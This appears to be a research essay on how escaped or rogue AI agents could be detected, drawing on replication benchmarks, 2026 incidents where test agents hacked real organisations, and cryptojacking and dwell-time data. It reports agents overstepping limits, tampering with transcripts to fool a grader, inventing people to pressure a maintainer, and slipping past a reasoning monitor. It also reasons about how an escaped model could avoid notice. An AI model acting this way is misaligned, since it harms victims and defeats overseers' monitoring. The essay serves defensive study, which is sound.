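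The little evidence on restraint comes from the Hugging Face incident. A commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* thought the group's behaviour overrode the ethical hesitations of individual agents. Those agents were trying to score well on a test and had no particular reason to stay small, so they are only loosely comparable to an escaped model. Still, the incident suggests that a few cautious copies would not keep a large group quiet.

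## What have AI agents done so far, and how were they discovered?

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can replicate inside closed networks, and in 2026 agents also got into several real systems without being told to. The experiments are better evidence of what agents can do. But nobody in the experiments was trying to catch the agents, so the real incidents are better evidence of who notices them.

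### Experiments on replication

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, an early set of replication tests. *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities: getting hold of the model's own weights, setting up a copy on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping those machines while staying out of human control. AISI tested small pieces of each ability separately, using simulated cloud companies and payment services where it could.

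The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but the scoring was generous because a model got credit for a task if at least one of ten attempts worked. A model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would get credit about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰). This scoring is a sensible way to find out whether a model has an ability at all, but it is much less useful for judging whether the model would survive on a monitored network, where each failed attempt might leave a record.

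The models did worst on some of the tasks that matter most for staying active, failing the identity check completely and struggling to set up copies that would keep running. AISI expected later models to do much better on identity checks because image generation was improving quickly, so the 2025 scores are not a reliable guide today. Its reasoning still holds, though. A model probably can't replicate unless it can do every component task, and even then it may fail to combine them.

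Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested hacking and self-replication together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), its researchers told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model on it. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%.

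These figures exclude refusals. That makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused 4 times out of 40, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and succeeded in 33% of the remaining attempts.

The Claude models installed a downloadable model from the Qwen family rather than copying themselves, because their own weights were on Anthropic's servers, out of the agents' reach. The 81% therefore measures how well a leading model can break in and set up somebody else's model. The downloadable models did copy their own weights, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one demonstration, it started on a machine in Canada with a single prompt and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which Air and colleagues stopped it.

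A larger Qwen model, with 122 billion parameters, took full control of the first server in 64% of attempts but got a working copy running in only 19%. For every working copy, it broke into more than two servers that it failed to use. Those servers didn't help the operation, but their owners could still find the break-in.

Its success rate also fell along the chain, to 9% on the second server and 6% on the third. If it had one attempt at each stage, it would get through all three about once in a thousand runs. An agent can keep trying, but each extra attempt gives someone another chance to notice.

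The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly objected that the study used soft targets. He is right, and this matters a great deal for survival, because nobody was reading the logs or ready to disconnect a server. His objection is weaker against the trend, because Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 attacked the same server, so how easy it was to attack can't explain why one succeeded so much more often than the other. The flaws were also easy examples of four types that are common in real software.

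*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the worm study that Clark's newsletter quoted, used a more varied network. The team built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and gave each one common real-world weaknesses. In each of 15 runs, they released a worm that ran on a downloadable model small enough for a single GPU and left it alone for a week.

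On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain was seven generations of copies. Guan and colleagues also found that agents sometimes set up ways to keep their access to a machine without being asked. This could make an operation harder to remove even if nobody planned it.

The team deliberately gave the worm no means of covering its tracks or reducing its network traffic, which should make it easier to catch than a careful attacker. But the study also had no defenders trying to catch it. Because the first choice makes survival harder and the second makes it easier, the study doesn't show how long such a worm would last in a real company.

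The experiment suggests where defenders might look. Machines without a GPU could not run the model, so they sent requests to hijacked machines that could. A defender who found one of those GPU machines could also see which others were connecting to it. Speed would matter too, because an organisation that took eleven days to open an investigation, as OpenAI did in July, would have started four days after the experiment ended.

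AISI's most recent test partly addresses the complaint about soft targets. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that the two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

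But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than intended. There were again no active defenders. The test also covered only breaking in, so the models didn't have to set up copies or keep them running afterwards. The test shows that a well-built network alone may not stop a leading model, which makes monitoring more important.

The agents in all these experiments were following instructions. Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies of whether models would copy themselves without being told to. In one, by Zhang and others in 2025, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In the other, from 2024, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Both situations were staged,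 unlike the incidents of 2026, although most of those began in tests.

### A miner in the training run

*Let It Flow*, a paper on an AI agent called ROME, describes an odd incident in a section about training data. A research team linked to Alibaba was training the agent, and Axios reported the incident a few months later in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

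*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the research team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured server or an outside hacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times, in different training runs.

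The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with the agent running code. The agent had used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to a machine outside the company. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them. The researchers called this a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

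It is unclear how long the agent had been mining before the firewall reacted. The headline's claim that it "freed itself" is also overstated. The agent got past the limits of its sandbox, but nothing in the paper suggests that its weights were copied or moved elsewhere.

The firewall showed that something was wrong, but the team needed the training logs to find the cause. Without the logs, the team might well have kept looking for a human intruder.

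Security companies also know from cryptojacking cases what mining traffic looks like, which helped the firewall. A model that used stolen GPUs to run itself would have no reason to contact a mining network, so it would not set off this alarm. Heavy processor use would also have been a poor clue here, since training servers are supposed to be busy.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

Two companies independently discovered the Hugging Face attack, and at first neither knew the other was looking at it. OpenAI's technical report shows that the warnings began long before the attack.

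Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Staff traced the scan to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic through a shared software server that it stopped working. The next day, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

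OpenAI thus had at least three chances to catch this before anything happened to Hugging Face. Its tools raised alarms, but the agents' job was to hack things, so signs of hacking looked like a test going well. A leader who had seen all three warnings together might have reacted differently, though OpenAI says that the people in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

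The agents were working on hacking exercises that people had set. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but they did so to look for something that might help them pass the exercises.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), several signals in the company's anomaly detection together pointed to a break-in. The system uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' first action to 9 July and their last to 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face therefore noticed within four and a half days at most. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that it lost some time because much of the attack took place over a weekend.

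The company also had logs of more than 17,000 events, which let it reconstruct the attack in hours, with AI doing most of the reading. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that directed the spread in Anthropic's small-device study.

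After all this work, Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done and that it was probably an AI agent. When it published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model the agent used or who was running it.

OpenAI and Hugging Face found out by chance that they were investigating the same agents. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day, its investigators found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. It is also the most useful one for defenders, because if the agents had been running on hijacked servers, nobody would have been there to contact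 Hugging Face.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, including the 700 or so that joined the attack.

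They also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. The alterations were small, and the agents made them because they wrongly thought the test's automatic grader would read the transcripts. But if agents will tamper with their records to pass a test, investigators can't assume those records are accurate. Investigators can check them against the messages and the victim's logs, provided the agents can't change those too.

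### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the following day.

In the tests, people told Claude models to break into invented companies. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and the models used it to break into three real organisations. As with OpenAI's agents, people had told them to hack something, but not these victims. The oldest incident dated from April, about three months earlier. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

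Outside security systems did catch one incident, in which a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had installed it. PyPI didn't need to know that an AI was responsible to catch the package, and learned this only when Anthropic explained.

The same model struggled with the more ordinary task of registering a PyPI account. It needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. According to Anthropic's later analysis, the model spent a stretch of roughly 260 of its 1,881 actions looking for a phone number, and briefly for money to buy one, but found neither. It eventually registered another way, but this kind of delay produces a long trail of failed sign-ups that other companies could spot.

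In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a group of test runs with internet access that the company's first search had missed. One of the runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude read those. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 77 working years to read them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

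That result is reassuring, but Anthropic was searching under nearly ideal conditions. It had a full record of the model's actions and written reasoning, and it knew roughly what it was looking for, yet it still missed a case the first time. An outside defender would have no record of the reasoning or of most of the actions.

A model's reasoning can even mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested several new monitoring systems on the old transcripts, and those that could block an agent as it worked caught the behaviour reliably. Another type, which reads the reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI case because the model had kept insisting in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. A network log records a connection to a real address, whatever the model thought the address was.

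### Britain and Australia

AISI had an incident of its own a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Almost all came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused. A member of the public had also become suspicious and examined the code safely. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the agent denied the accusation and rewrote its history to look harmless. OpenAI disclosed two further incidents on the same day, including a break-in at a real website.

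AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when data began to leave one of its systems through an anonymity network. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes and shut down all the test runs within an hour. The episode lasted three days at most.

The alarm came from general network monitoring, because AISI had built nothing to watch the test as it ran. The agent had used the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Hardly anybody on the monitored network used such a service, so this was one of the most noticeable things the agent could have done.

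In an Australian case, the people affected took far longer to find out. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Three months is a long time for a victim to be unaware of a breach, especially if the intruder is still active. The delay also shows that a developer's discovery of a breach does not help the victim until somebody passes it on.

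### A criminal's agent walks into a decoy

In the case closest to what an escaped model might do, people were behind the agent. Security researchers at Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy meant only to attract attackers, that imitated an AI service carelessly left open to the internet. Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the honeypot caught an agent looking for other people's models to run on.

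The agent's operators designed it to take up to 100,000 actions without asking for approval. It was supposed to find vulnerable machines, steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and reinfect any machine that the owner had cleaned. Symantec captured the instructions in the summer of 2026 and published its findings on 21 October. It is not known how long the agent had been active before then.

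The decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was meant to do, but not how often it succeeded or how many machines it had already taken over. Some of the about 74 tools listed may never have worked.

A honeypot is a decoy with no real customers, so any visit is at least slightly suspicious. Sorting the visits was still hard, because the honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses and somebody had to recognise the interesting ones.

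Symantec got the agent's full instructions because the agent had no model of its own and had to send them to whatever model it found, which this time was a fake. An exfiltrated model carries its own weights, so it would not need to send its instructions to another model. It might still connect to a decoy while looking for compute, but the defender would probably learn much less that way.

### Which of these records would an escaped model leave?

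The table compares how the cases were discovered. In the test cases, people had asked the agents to hack, but not to attack these particular victims.

| Case | Did a person order it? | Who noticed first | What identified the agent | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | No | Cloud firewall | Training logs | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | Hacking test, other target | Hugging Face | Agents' files at OpenAI, matching credentials | At most 4.5 days for the victim, 11 for OpenAI |
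| Anthropic, PyPI package | Hacking test, other target | PyPI removed the package | Anthropic's transcripts | An hour for the package, longer for the agent |
| Anthropic, two other July disclosures | Hacking test, other target | Anthropic | Anthropic's transcripts | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic, January case | Hacking test, other target | Anthropic | Anthropic's transcripts | About 7 months |
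| AISI | Hacking test, other target | AISI's network monitoring | AISI's transcripts | At most 3 days |
| Symantec | Yes | Symantec's decoy | The agent's own instructions | Unclear |

There are eight cases, counting Anthropic's four separately. In four of them, people or systems outside the developer or tester noticed something wrong (Hugging Face, PyPI, the software project in the AISI case, and Symantec). But in every case except the one with criminals behind it, establishing which agent was responsible required the records of the organisation running it.

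If a model escaped, its developer would have no transcripts of what the escaped copy did and no training logs to compare with a firewall's timestamps. A search of 481 million files, therefore, would not reveal the copy's actions.

Victims would still have logs of what happened on their machines, registries would still scan for malicious software, and decoys would still attract visitors. A cloud firewall could also raise an alarm. The owner of a hijacked server would receive it and have good reason to act, but if the model had rented the server, the alarm might go to the model itself, and then only the cloud company could respond.

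The times to discovery are also what we would expect if growing makes an operation harder to hide. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together, and the company noticed within days. In Anthropic's cases, single agents broke in, and the organisations that Anthropic reached about the July disclosures had not noticed.

This comparison is weak, though. Hugging Face is a technology company that uses AI to read its security alerts, and the other victims may have had much less monitoring. Anthropic's agents also worked for only about 10 to 34 hours per run, whereas an escaped model would have to keep using its machines, which would give its victims more time to notice.

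A more basic problem with counting discoveries is that people found many of these cases because they had started to look. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement, without which the January case might still be unnoticed. Even METR's broader survey of agents acting against their users' wishes, which listed 44 incidents in May 2026, relied on non-public information from four companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Nobody can conduct a similar survey of models that have escaped.

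This slightly weakens the earlier argument that a large population of escaped models would have been discovered by now. That argument depends on somebody both noticing a copy and recognising it as an escaped model. ROME's developers first mistook their own agent for an outside hacker, and Hugging Face could not identify its intruder without help. A victim of an escaped model might well detect the break-in and clean up the machine, but assume it was ordinary crime.

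## How is stolen computing power discovered, and after how long?

Criminals have stolen computing power on a large scale for more than a decade, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Mining is a long calculation that keeps a cryptocurrency's shared ledger consistent, and whoever does it can earn new coins. Because mining takes a lot of hardware and electricity, criminals known as cryptojackers run it on other people's computers.

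Cryptojackers want to use other people's processors for as long as possible, as an escaped model would. Their mining software earns money only while it runs, so they gain from every day that the owner fails to notice it. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, have to announce themselves to get paid, and data thieves can leave after copying the files. Cryptojacking cases are therefore the closest large-scale evidence on how compute theft by an escaped model might be discovered.

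### What thieves do with stolen cloud accounts

Google has published figures on this for several years, and at first sight cryptocurrency mining seems to have almost disappeared from them. In 2021, most of the compromised machines that Google examined were mining, according to the security news site Cyware. ITPro's *Compromised Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* reports that intruders got into some machines in as little as 30 minutes. Google's analysts concluded that the intruders were scanning all of Google's addresses for anything unsecured rather than targeting particular customers.

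The figures for 2024 come from Enzoic's *Google Threat Horizon Analysis* and Security Boulevard's *Google Issues Cloud Security Wake-Up Call as Threats Evolve* (2025), and those for late 2025 from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026).

| Period | Cases counted | What the intruders did |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 compromised machines on Google's cloud | 86% mined, 10% scanned for other targets |
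| First half of 2024 | Google's case studies of cloud break-ins | About 60% mined, 24% tried to move further into the network |
| Second half of 2024 | Cloud break-ins in Google's next report | 62% moved further into the cloud environment |
| Second half of 2025 | Cloud cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm | 73% went after data, 5% hijacked infrastructure |

These rows count different things, so they don't show a decline. The 2021 figure covers machines on one company's cloud. The 2025 figure covers organisations that Mandiant helped, and a company is much more likely to call in investigators over stolen customer data than over a miner. Even the 5% isn't about mining, since Google Cloud's examples are of intruders using their victims' services to send phishing messages.

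The same report shows that mining continues. In late 2025, intruders were installing miners about 48 hours after a serious flaw in a popular web framework became public. In July 2026, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported miners on the servers that companies use to access AI models. But nobody seems to have a current figure for the share of hijacked machines used for mining.

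### What gives a miner away

A miner can show up in the bill, the processor load, the network traffic, the list of machines in an account, or a complaint from somebody else. Different people see each of these signs, and they often don't talk to each other.

In a large company, the bill for stolen computing power may go to a finance department that does not know which servers should be running. The cloud company can see the usage earlier, because it measures what it later charges for. Google Cloud also has a financial reason to catch miners, because it has a programme that helps customers with the cost of undetected cryptocurrency mining on their rented machines if they have followed its advice on detection.

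Heavy processor load may slow a machine enough for its user to notice, and monitoring tools can measure it. But malware in control of a computer can tamper with those tools, as Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil point out in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019). Some miners also work only while the computer is idle, so the owner doesn't notice a slowdown. A cloud company can measure load from outside the rented machine, where the malware can't interfere. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest that electricity companies could use smart meters to look for mining on home computers, but knew of no such system for ordinary computers.

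Network traffic is the most specific sign of mining. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines the work of many computers and divides the reward. A miner has to contact the pool and identify itself, usually with the address of the wallet that receives the money. The victim's network operator can see the connection, and a firewall with a list of known pools can flag it. This kind of traffic helped expose the Alibaba-linked agent. The pool's operator can see more than any victim can, because it can count the computers working for one wallet.

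An account's owner and the cloud company can both see new machines and accounts. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described attackers who started more than 500 new mining machines every 20 seconds. That many unordered servers are easier to notice than one server that is slightly busier than usual, which a person might take days to spot. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons* describes a group that gained extra privileges in its victims' accounts and then charged its costs to their billing accounts, which leaves a record in the account as well as on the bill.

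Complaints from outsiders can reveal stolen computing power. A tenth of the compromised machines in the 2021 sample were scanning the internet for more victims, and operators of the scanned systems can report the scanning machine's address to the cloud company. Outsiders have much less reason to complain about a machine that only mines cryptocurrency.

### What one hijacked server costs

An eight-processor server is the smallest ordinary machine that can hold a trillion-parameter model. Running the server all day uses 8 × 24 = 192 processor-hours. Rental prices vary widely between sellers, but at an assumed $3 per processor-hour, it costs $576 a day, or $17,280 in a 30-day month.

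That is easier to notice when the owner's usual bill is small. If a small firm normally pays $180 a month for cloud services, or $6 a day, the server would multiply its daily costs by almost a hundred. For a company that spends $1 million a month, the same server would add 1.7%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary busy week.

This assumes that the thief starts a new server on the victim's account. If the thief uses a server that the victim already rents around the clock, the bill may not change, because the provider charges by the hour and not by how hard the processors work. The victim would have to notice the extra load instead. On a server with changing workloads, a rise in processor use from 60% to 65% could easily pass for normal use.

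Victims who own their hardware get an electricity bill rather than a rental bill. A server drawing ten kilowatts uses 240 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $36 at 15 cents each. If an extra 5% of load adds about 5% to that, the theft adds less than $2 a day. Bills are therefore a good way to detect new machines, but a very poor way to detect the use of spare capacity on machines that are already running.

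Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) gives the best-known comparison of victims' losses with thieves' earnings. The company traced about $8,100 in cryptocurrency to the group TeamTNT and estimated that mining it cost the victims more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar mined. Lang's *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (2022) calls the full impact "unknowable".

The ratio is often repeated, but the evidence for it is limited. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make*, it comes from a single campaign, and Sysdig may have missed some of the group's wallets. If so, the group earned more and stole more compute than Sysdig counted. Sysdig also estimated the cost from the price of mining a coin on Amazon's cloud, rather than by adding up victims' bills.

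The campaign used more than 10,000 compromised machines, so the average loss was at most about $43 per machine. An owner with one infected machine might not have investigated a loss that small.

A miner has to turn stolen compute into money and loses about 98% of its value in doing so. By Sysdig's figures, to make $1,000 a miner runs up $53,000 in bills, or about three months of the server above. An escaped model running on the stolen processors uses the compute directly, so it may be able to steal far less than a miner and still meet its goals.

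### LLMjacking

Since 2024, thieves have also been stealing AI output directly. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to reach AI models at the account owner's expense and apparently meant to sell the access. Their tools could check credentials for ten AI services.

Brucato also calculated the worst case at the prices of the time. Claude 2 cost on average $0.016 per thousand tokens, and an account could process 500,000 tokens a minute in each of Amazon's regions, which comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, per region. With four regions in use, the owner would lose $46,080 a day, as much as 80 hijacked servers would cost at the price assumed above. This is the most the account's limits would allow in four regions, and no victim in that case is known to have lost that much.

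Within months, a real theft was running up charges four to five times as fast. MSSP Alert reports that in July 2024, Sysdig saw 80,000 calls to a model in three hours, which cost the victim $24,000 to $30,000. One person might take 80 to 160 days to make that many calls, at 500 to 1,000 a day, so the access had probably been shared or sold. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) lists the likely customers as people who want free use, people banned by AI companies, and people in sanctioned countries.

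By 2026 the victims included very small businesses. Techzine reports that somebody used a stolen key to run up $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models over two days in February. The key belonged to a startup of three developers in Mexico that normally paid Google about $180 a month.

Other owners described their losses on Google's developer forum. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026) reports a loss of roughly $6,000 in about 40 minutes in April. The project had been idle since November, and Google's automated systems suspended it shortly after the spike. An idle account is about the easiest case for a detector, because any use is unusual.

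The family behind a Brazilian tyre shop says in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) that thieves ran up a $14,000 bill using a key meant for Google's maps, which also worked for its AI models. The billing data took ten hours to appear. In the thread *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* (2026), a business owner reports coming home to find £8,500 gone from a bank account, after £14,500 of use in a single day.

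These are the owners' own accounts, and people who lost $20 have little reason to post on a forum. Still, the cases show how expensive delay can be. At $10,000 an hour, the highest rate in Sysdig's July 2024 case, a theft would cost $100,000 before any of it appeared on a bill that runs ten hours late. Usage alerts can react sooner than spending alerts, and a hard spending limit would cap the loss even if nobody was watching.

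The thieves in these cases made little effort to stay unnoticed. A stolen key is cheap and may stop working at any time, so it makes sense to use it up quickly. An escaped model that depended on one machine to survive would have more reason to avoid notice.

Sysdig analysed an intruder who found credentials in publicly readable storage, raised its privileges in under ten minutes, and used the victim's AI models. The intruder also started GPU machines to train a model, and an escaped model might commit the same kind of theft to improve itself. Several signs suggested that the intruder was using AI to automate the attack.

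### How long did miners last?

The largest study of mining malware, now rather old, measured how long thieves kept getting paid, which most security reports don't. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and identified 1.2 million as miners or their supporting programs. They ran samples in a closed environment and examined the code to find the wallets that received the proceeds. Then they grouped samples that shared wallets, servers or other infrastructure into campaigns.

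For Monero, by then the criminals' favourite currency, they could look up how much each wallet had received from many of the pools. They found 2,235 campaigns that had together earned about $58 million and mined more than 4% of all Monero in circulation. The ten largest campaigns mined about 60% of these coins, while 90% of campaigns mined fewer than 100 coins each, worth less than about $5,400 at the study's average price.

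Of those smallest campaigns, about 70% lasted less than a year. Of the 15 campaigns that each mined more than 10,000 coins, 11 lasted at least three years. Their long survival could easily be the cause of their size rather than the result, since a miner that survives longer has more time to earn. Mining was also easier in the early days, and seven of the 15 started in 2014. One of the top ten started that year and mined 20,694 coins worth $38,000, while another started in 2016 and mined a similar number worth $5 million.

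The study does show that some large thefts continued for years. The most profitable campaign, active from June 2016 until at least April 2019, earned about $20 million. In September 2018, the researchers reported its wallets to the biggest mining pools, and one pool banned two of the wallets the next month. Computers at 5,352 internet addresses had been mining for one of them, and computers at 8,099 addresses for the other. The operator moved to another pool, but the campaign's income fell considerably after the ban and a change in Monero's software.

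That ban is a fairly direct example of size attracting attention. The most cooperative pool blocked only wallets with many connections. Criminals on underground forums knew about the risk, and some recommended keeping a mining botnet below 2,000 machines to balance profit against how long the botnet would last. Others used intermediaries that made many computers look like one, so the pool's count was not always reliable.

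According to the study, most campaigns ended because Monero changed the calculation that miners perform, as it does from time to time. Miners with outdated software then earn nothing. Only 28% of the campaigns were still receiving money after the change in April 2018, 11% after the one in October, and under 4% after the one in March 2019. Some would have stopped anyway, and the data ended only weeks after the last change, so a few operators may have updated later. But the pattern suggests that Monero's routine updates did more to end mining campaigns than the victims did.

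After a Monero update, an outdated miner stops earning money but keeps using the victim's processors. Payment records therefore show when thieves stopped earning, but the miner could have kept running undetected for months afterward. An escaped model would face no equivalent of these updates, because its weights keep working however old they are.

### Dwell time

The best regular figures on how long intruders go unnoticed cover break-ins in general. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the company's investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, meaning how long an intruder was inside before being found, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Fixed Intel, a security news site, gives earlier medians of 146 days in 2015 and 10 days in 2023.

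Some of the fall in dwell time since 2015 probably comes from ransomware, because attackers reveal themselves when they demand money. In 2025, victims learned of the break-in from the attackers in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases. Across all cases, organisations noticed the break-in themselves 52% of the time, and outsiders such as the police or a security company told them 34% of the time.

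An escaped model that wanted to keep its machines would not send a ransom note, so the relevant intrusions are those that attackers did not announce. Organisations found about 60% of these themselves and learned of about 40% from outsiders. The median time to discovery was nine days when the organisation found the intruder itself and 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm.

Mandiant reports that intruders who want to stay go undetected for much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. That is almost nine times the overall median. The IT workers are a particularly useful comparison because they have valid accounts and do real work, so much of their activity looks like that of any other employee.

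Break-ins using spying software called BRICKSTORM went undetected even longer, for an average of 393 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they found the intruder, they had lost the records of its first 300 days or so. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends keeping logs for much longer and storing copies in a central place.

BRICKSTORM often ran on network equipment that has little storage and can't run ordinary security software. A capable model wouldn't fit there and would need a machine with far more memory. Such machines are usually easier to monitor, so this blind spot is less useful to an escaped model than to a spy, who only needs access.

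None of these figures measures compute theft. Mandiant investigates serious, targeted attacks, mostly on organisations that can afford investigators, so its median dwell time is a poor guide to how long a hijacked gaming computer goes unnoticed. Dwell times are probably longer for people without a security team, but there are no comparable statistics to check this.

### How far does the comparison with mining hold?

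The comparison with cryptomining is weakest on network traffic. Defenders can keep lists of mining pools and watch for connections to them, but an escaped model has no reason to contact a mining pool. It may contact only ordinary websites and other companies' servers, as legitimate AI services do.

Running a language model also looks more normal than mining cryptocurrency. Hardly any business has a reason to mine Monero on its web servers, so a defender who recognises mining can usually conclude that something is wrong. But most GPU servers in 2026 are there to run language models, so a defender learns almost nothing from seeing one running. The defender needs to know whose model it is and who is using it, and can't work out either from processor load.

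LLMjacking shows the same difficulty. Brucato explains that Amazon's standard log records each call to a model but not the prompt or the response, which owners can see only if they switch on more detailed logging. Without it, moderate use of a stolen account looks like an employee who has started using AI a bit more. The published cases were discovered through their volume and cost, both of which a more patient thief would keep lower.

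In other ways, a model is easier to spot than a miner. Mining software is small and runs on almost anything, while a trillion-parameter model fills about 500 GB of fast memory even when idle. An operator who checks memory as well as load could see that something large is loaded. A GPU server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory in use and no scheduled job is worth investigating, as is an unexplained file of that size.

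Cryptojackers also lose little when an owner cleans an infected machine, because they can infect another. An escaped model with thousands of copies might be just as careless, but one with only a few would have good reason to be more careful, since it could lose them all if an investigator recognised what was running. The record of mining cases therefore probably makes a small, patient operation look easier to find than it would be. It is a fairly good guide to how sudden growth would be noticed, because five hundred unexplained servers are suspicious whatever they compute.

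### The cases nobody found

Every number in this record comes from a theft that somebody discovered. To avoid false positives, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil generally counted a program as malware only if at least ten antivirus products flagged it, and they say their totals are therefore too low. This rule also made the miners best at avoiding antivirus software the least likely to be in the study. Some very profitable campaigns appeared with only six or nine samples, which suggests that either those samples had infected a great many computers or the campaigns' other samples had escaped detection.

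Dwell times have the same bias. Suppose intruders break into 100 servers and defenders eventually find 60 of the break-ins, half of them within 14 days. The published median, which counts only those 60, is 14 days. But defenders have found only 30 of the 100 by then, and the true median is the time it takes to find 50, which is longer and could be much longer. If defenders had found fewer than 50, half of them within 14 days, the published median would still be 14 days, even though most of the break-ins were never discovered.

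Early statistics on escaped models would also make them look quick to find, because the slow cases would only appear years later. If the first model had escaped in June 2026 and others had followed, every case on record by early December would have a dwell time of about six months or less, because no more time had passed.

Defenders can sometimes estimate how many hijacked servers they have missed by comparing independent searches, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a cloud company finds 40 hijacked servers on its network and an outside security firm finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The cloud company has found 12 of the firm's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all hijacked servers, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58, so both searches missed about 42.

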